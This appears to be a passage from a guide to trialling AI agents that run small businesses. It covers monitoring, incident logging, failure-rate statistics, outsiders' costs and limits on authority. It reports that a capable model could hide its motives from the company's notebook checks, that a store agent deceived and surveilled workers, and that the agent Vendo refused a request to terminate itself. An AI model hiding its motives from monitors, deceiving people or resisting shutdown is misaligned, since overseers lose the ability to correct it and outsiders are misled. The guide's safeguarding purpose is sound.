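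Every day, the company also asks each agent to reflect on its goals. It gives each agent a notebook and tells the agent that the notebook is private, but company staff read it. The company accepts that a more capable model could hide its real motives from these checks.

These monitors had instructions to look for misalignment and obviously harmful content, and an order for 6,000 napkins is neither. An owner who wants to catch common-sense and context gaps should give the monitor a description of the site and ask it which facts must be true for each purchase to make sense. The monitor should preferably use a different model from the agent's, for the same reason that Anthropic's CEO agent was a weak check on the shopkeeper.

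### Writing an incident down

A short form is enough, as long as somebody completes it the same day. Here it is filled in for three incidents from the trials.

| Action | Missing fact | Who noticed | Cost | Recurrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered 120 eggs | The kitchen has no stove | Baristas | Not published | None reported |
| Placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours | Earlier orders were on their way | Not published | $106 in delivery fees | Other repeated orders |
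| Asked an employee to pick up a "coaster" | It was a fixed electrical cover | The employee | A few minutes each time | Repeatedly |

The gaps in the table are a reason to use the form. Although these incidents are among the best known in the field, nobody outside Andon Labs can say how much the eggs cost.

The cost column should include other people's time, such as the half hour a supplier spends reversing an order. The form should also include mistakes that someone caught in time. The email to MIT about algorithms did no harm because a reviewer stopped it, but it shows the same gap as an email that got through. The recurrence column needs to be checked again a few weeks later, and it is the best evidence of whether a correction worked.

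The form has no column for how serious or harmful the incident was, because hasty labels are unreliable and people can judge this later if the facts are recorded. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. The summary in its entry *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) says that no direct harm has yet occurred, but the explanation below it says that the system directly led to violations of labour rights.

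### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has done n independent tasks without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the owner can rule out any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tasks without a mistake, the owner can therefore rule out failure rates above 1%.

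If the agent at the guest house makes five purchases a day, 300 purchases take 60 days. A failure rate of 1% would still mean a bad purchase every 20 days on average. The owner could tolerate that for paper towels, but not for the breakfast of a guest with a nut allergy. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the owner would need 3,000 purchases without a failure, which would take about 20 months. No trial will be long enough to test rare decisions such as hiring, so a person should keep making them.

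Most agents will make at least one mistake, and the trial then needs to be longer.

| Mistakes seen in n tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks needed to rule out a rate above 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 775 |

Restarting the count after a mistake makes sense only if the owner has changed something that could have removed the cause. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time will take about 1,900 tasks on average to complete 300 in a row without a mistake, so the owner who keeps restarting the count for 13 months will probably get a clean run even if the agent hasn't improved.

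The formula also covers only the mistakes that somebody notices. If reviewers catch half of them, 300 tasks with no reported mistakes rule out only error rates above 2%. The planted bad orders also show the owner roughly what share reviewers miss.

Finally, the tasks have to be of the same kind. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT had six of its robots staff a Shanghai shop for 24 hours. Of the 1,730 tasks it counted, 683 were greetings and other customer service, and only 147 were making a cup of coffee, according to CHIP.pl's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026). The robots made mistakes, but even if they had made none, the trial would have ruled out failure rates above 0.2% only for all the tasks combined. For coffee, it would have ruled out only rates above 2%.

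### How many kinds of mistake are still unseen

Even if an agent rarely fails, its next mistake may be of a kind the owner hasn't seen. The chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is roughly the number of classes seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose the guest house has recorded 40 incidents in eight weeks. Thirty fall into six classes, such as repeated orders and missed deadlines, and each of the other ten is the only one of its class. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new class is 10/40, or 25%. This is because, if each of the 40 incidents is treated in turn as the latest, ten of them are unlike any of the other 39.

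At five incidents a week, this means slightly more than one new kind of mistake each week. The owner should probably not give the agent more authority yet, because nobody can write a rule against a mistake they haven't imagined. If the number of kinds seen only once has fallen to four after 80 incidents, the estimate is 5%, and most later incidents will be of kinds already seen.

With only 40 incidents, the 25% estimate could easily be off by ten points or more. The estimate also depends on how finely the owner divides the classes. Eggs without a stove and frozen berries without a freezer are two classes if the owner names them after the food, but one if the class is "needs equipment that the site lacks". The second kind of description is more useful, and the owner should choose such descriptions before counting. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so a new class could be as minor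 as a surplus of napkins or as serious as a blocked fire exit.

### Why both estimates can mislead

Both calculations assume that observations are independent and made under the same conditions, but an agent's decisions depend on its history. For example, it sees many of the same messages when it places Monday's and Tuesday's orders. If mistakes come from conditions that last about a week, such as a supplier's changed deadline or an overfull context window, 60 days of purchases are closer to eight observations than to 300. Eight weeks without a mistake are still consistent with mistakes occurring in up to 31% of weeks.

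Dependence between incidents also makes the estimate of new classes too low. If one lapse leads to ten duplicate orders and the owner records each order separately, the 40 incidents become 49, and the estimate drops from 25% to about 20% although the owner has learned nothing. It is better to record the lapse once and note the ten orders under recurrence.

People who try to trick the agent are a different problem, because they look for a weak point and, once they find one, keep using it. A trial with three hundred honest customers shows very little about how the agent will respond to the next person who tries to trick it.

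When the owner replaces the model, both counts should start again, because the old model's clean orders are poor evidence about the new one. Regular upgrades are still sensible. The owner can run the new model through repeatable tests built from old incidents, then keep it in the approval stage for a while. The same applies after a large change to the scaffold.

At a new site, the agent will lack different facts. An agent that has learned not to buy washing powder will be wrong in a second guest house that has its own washing machines. The owner can reuse the tests and the incident form there, but can't count the 300 clean purchases from the first guest house as evidence that the agent is ready for the second.

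### How long to run it

The number of tasks sets a minimum, but some mistakes also need time to appear.

The café's empty food counter is a good example. According to Kenh14, the agent stopped buying fresh food in the summer because unsold pastries were going to waste. By November, the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball. If a trial had ended in July, the drop in waste might have looked like a success. By November, the loss of customers was visible. Sales may have been falling anyway, but it is believable that the lack of food drove customers away.

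Forgetting also takes time to show up in a trial. An agent's staff handbook stays in its context window until enough other text pushes it out, so a two-week trial will make the agent's memory look better than it is. Conditions can also change within a single day. During AGIBOT's 24-hour shift, the bin filled up at night, and the cleaning robot then left the shop and wandered off, according to Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026). An afternoon's demonstration would probably have missed this failure.

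For the guest house, a reasonable plan might be four weeks of silent proposals, two to three months with approval and another three months of limited authority. The trial would last about six to seven months and should include a fully booked period, a quiet month, at least one public holiday and a change of supplier. Its length is a drawback because a better model will probably appear before it ends. An owner who can't wait can shorten the trial by keeping more kinds of action under approval.

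The owner should also set the end date and the pass mark in advance. An Associated Press report, reprinted in Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, said it was unclear how long the café experiment would last. An open-ended trial may suit research, but a business without an end date can keep extending the trial of a failing agent.

### People who never agreed to take part

Willison finds these trials entertaining but objects when they take up the time of people who haven't opted in. His examples are the police officers who had to deal with the café agent's sketch and the suppliers who received its "EMERGENCY" emails. In an earlier incident, agents in an experiment called AI Village infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him an unsolicited thank-you email. Willison considers the café worse because the suppliers had to correct somebody else's mistakes, while Pike only had to read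 a message.

Human café owners also send the police bad sketches, and each one takes an official perhaps half an hour to handle. But drawing a sketch takes the owner time too, which discourages careless applications. An agent can produce applications with almost no effort, so this deterrent is much weaker. If thousands of businesses ran such agents, the time officials lost would add up.

People who dealt with the San Francisco shop had similar reasons to complain. Its agent found painters through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life. The OECD database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* treats one painter's reaction, reported by NBC News, as a sign of emotional and reputational harm from deceptive dealings. The entry doesn't quote the painter, and its assessment is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence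 of how serious the harm was. Still, a painter who accepts a job by phone can reasonably expect to know whether the client is a person and who to call if the instructions make no sense.

Customers lose time as well. The two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess who couldn't pay in the shop spent about two weeks exchanging emails with the agent, The Next Web reports. The payment links failed, some messages got no reply, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken.

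The workers did take the job, but SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the San Francisco agent interviewed them without saying up front that an AI would be their only boss. When one of them, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human during the hiring process, the agent said no. The agent also watches the shop through security cameras, which the OECD entry describes as surveillance of workers. In Stockholm, the baristas had to deal with the night messages and the requests to pay for supplies.

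Andon Labs replies that the shop is a controlled experiment. The company formally employs everyone who works there, with "guaranteed pay, fair wages, and full legal protections", and says that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. People at the company reviewed the August dismissal before carrying it out, and Petersson says they would step in to stop an illegal or unethical decision. Swedish labour inspectors examined the café and passed it, according to Lichtenberg's article.

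These protections go beyond what many small employers offer. For example, workers still get paid when the agent cancels their shifts. But guaranteed pay doesn't prevent messages at 2 a.m., and the protections don't cover applicants, painters, suppliers or the police. The review of the dismissal was also less independent than it sounds, because the company had prompted the recommendation it then reviewed. In a post quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, the company admits that the agent "needed a nudge from us".

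The protections may not last either. In a part of its launch statement quoted by blooloop, a news site for the attractions industry, the company says that people won't be able to stay in the loop as this work continues, and that such guarantees will then become "intractable". An ordinary café owner who buys an agent may lack these protections from the start, with no engineers watching the logs.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports the company's broader defence that AI-run businesses are coming regardless, and that it would rather run them first while monitoring every interaction. This is a good argument for holding trials, but it doesn't show that outsiders have to take part unknowingly. Andon Labs could have asked a few wholesalers to accept the agent's orders for a fee, and a person could have read the agent's application before it went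 to the police.

Checking every outgoing message that affects outsiders, as Willison proposes, would make the trial somewhat less realistic, because the owner would no longer see how an unprepared supplier reacts to five emergencies in a week. The owner would still see what the agent tried to send, which is most of what they need to know about its judgment. The work is also manageable for a small business. If the agent writes ten such messages a day and each takes a minute to check, the owner spends ten minutes a day on them.

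### Limits for the guest house

The limits below follow from the incidents and objections. The amounts suit a small business and would need adjusting elsewhere.

| Limit during the trial | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| At most $200 a day, including goods on their way | Repeated orders and large useless ones |
| No credit, wages, contracts or unusual discounts without approval | Promises that a payment limit doesn't catch |
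| A person reads every message to an authority, and every message to a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part | Bad applications and false emergencies |
| Messages to outsiders say that an AI wrote them and give a person's telephone number | Painters, customers and suppliers with nobody to call |
| Job adverts say that an AI will manage the work, and a person makes the offer | Applicants who find out during the interview |
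| Routine messages reach staff only during their shifts, and staff never pay for supplies | Night messages and informal loans to the employer |
| A person decides on warnings and dismissals before seeing the agent's recommendation | A review that only confirms what the agent suggested |
| The agent uses cameras to check stock and deliveries, not to judge staff | Surveillance |
| A named person is responsible for food safety, allergies and electrical equipment | Injuries for which nobody takes responsibility |

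The last row is a response to Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, who asked in the Associated Press report who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. An agent can't pay compensation or appear in court, so the owner needs an answer before serving the first breakfast.

The owner should also set aside money to compensate outsiders, such as a supplier who spends time undoing a wrong order. This is fair to the supplier, and the accounts then include a cost that others would otherwise bear without the owner noticing.

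Some events should send the agent back to an earlier stage at once, including any message in another person's name, any risk to someone's safety, and any costly mistake repeated after a clear correction. The owner must be able to freeze the payment card and the email account without the agent's cooperation. When a member of Fortune's staff asked the agent Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, it refused. That may have been the right response to someone who wasn't its operator, but an owner should be able to switch an agent off without its agreement.
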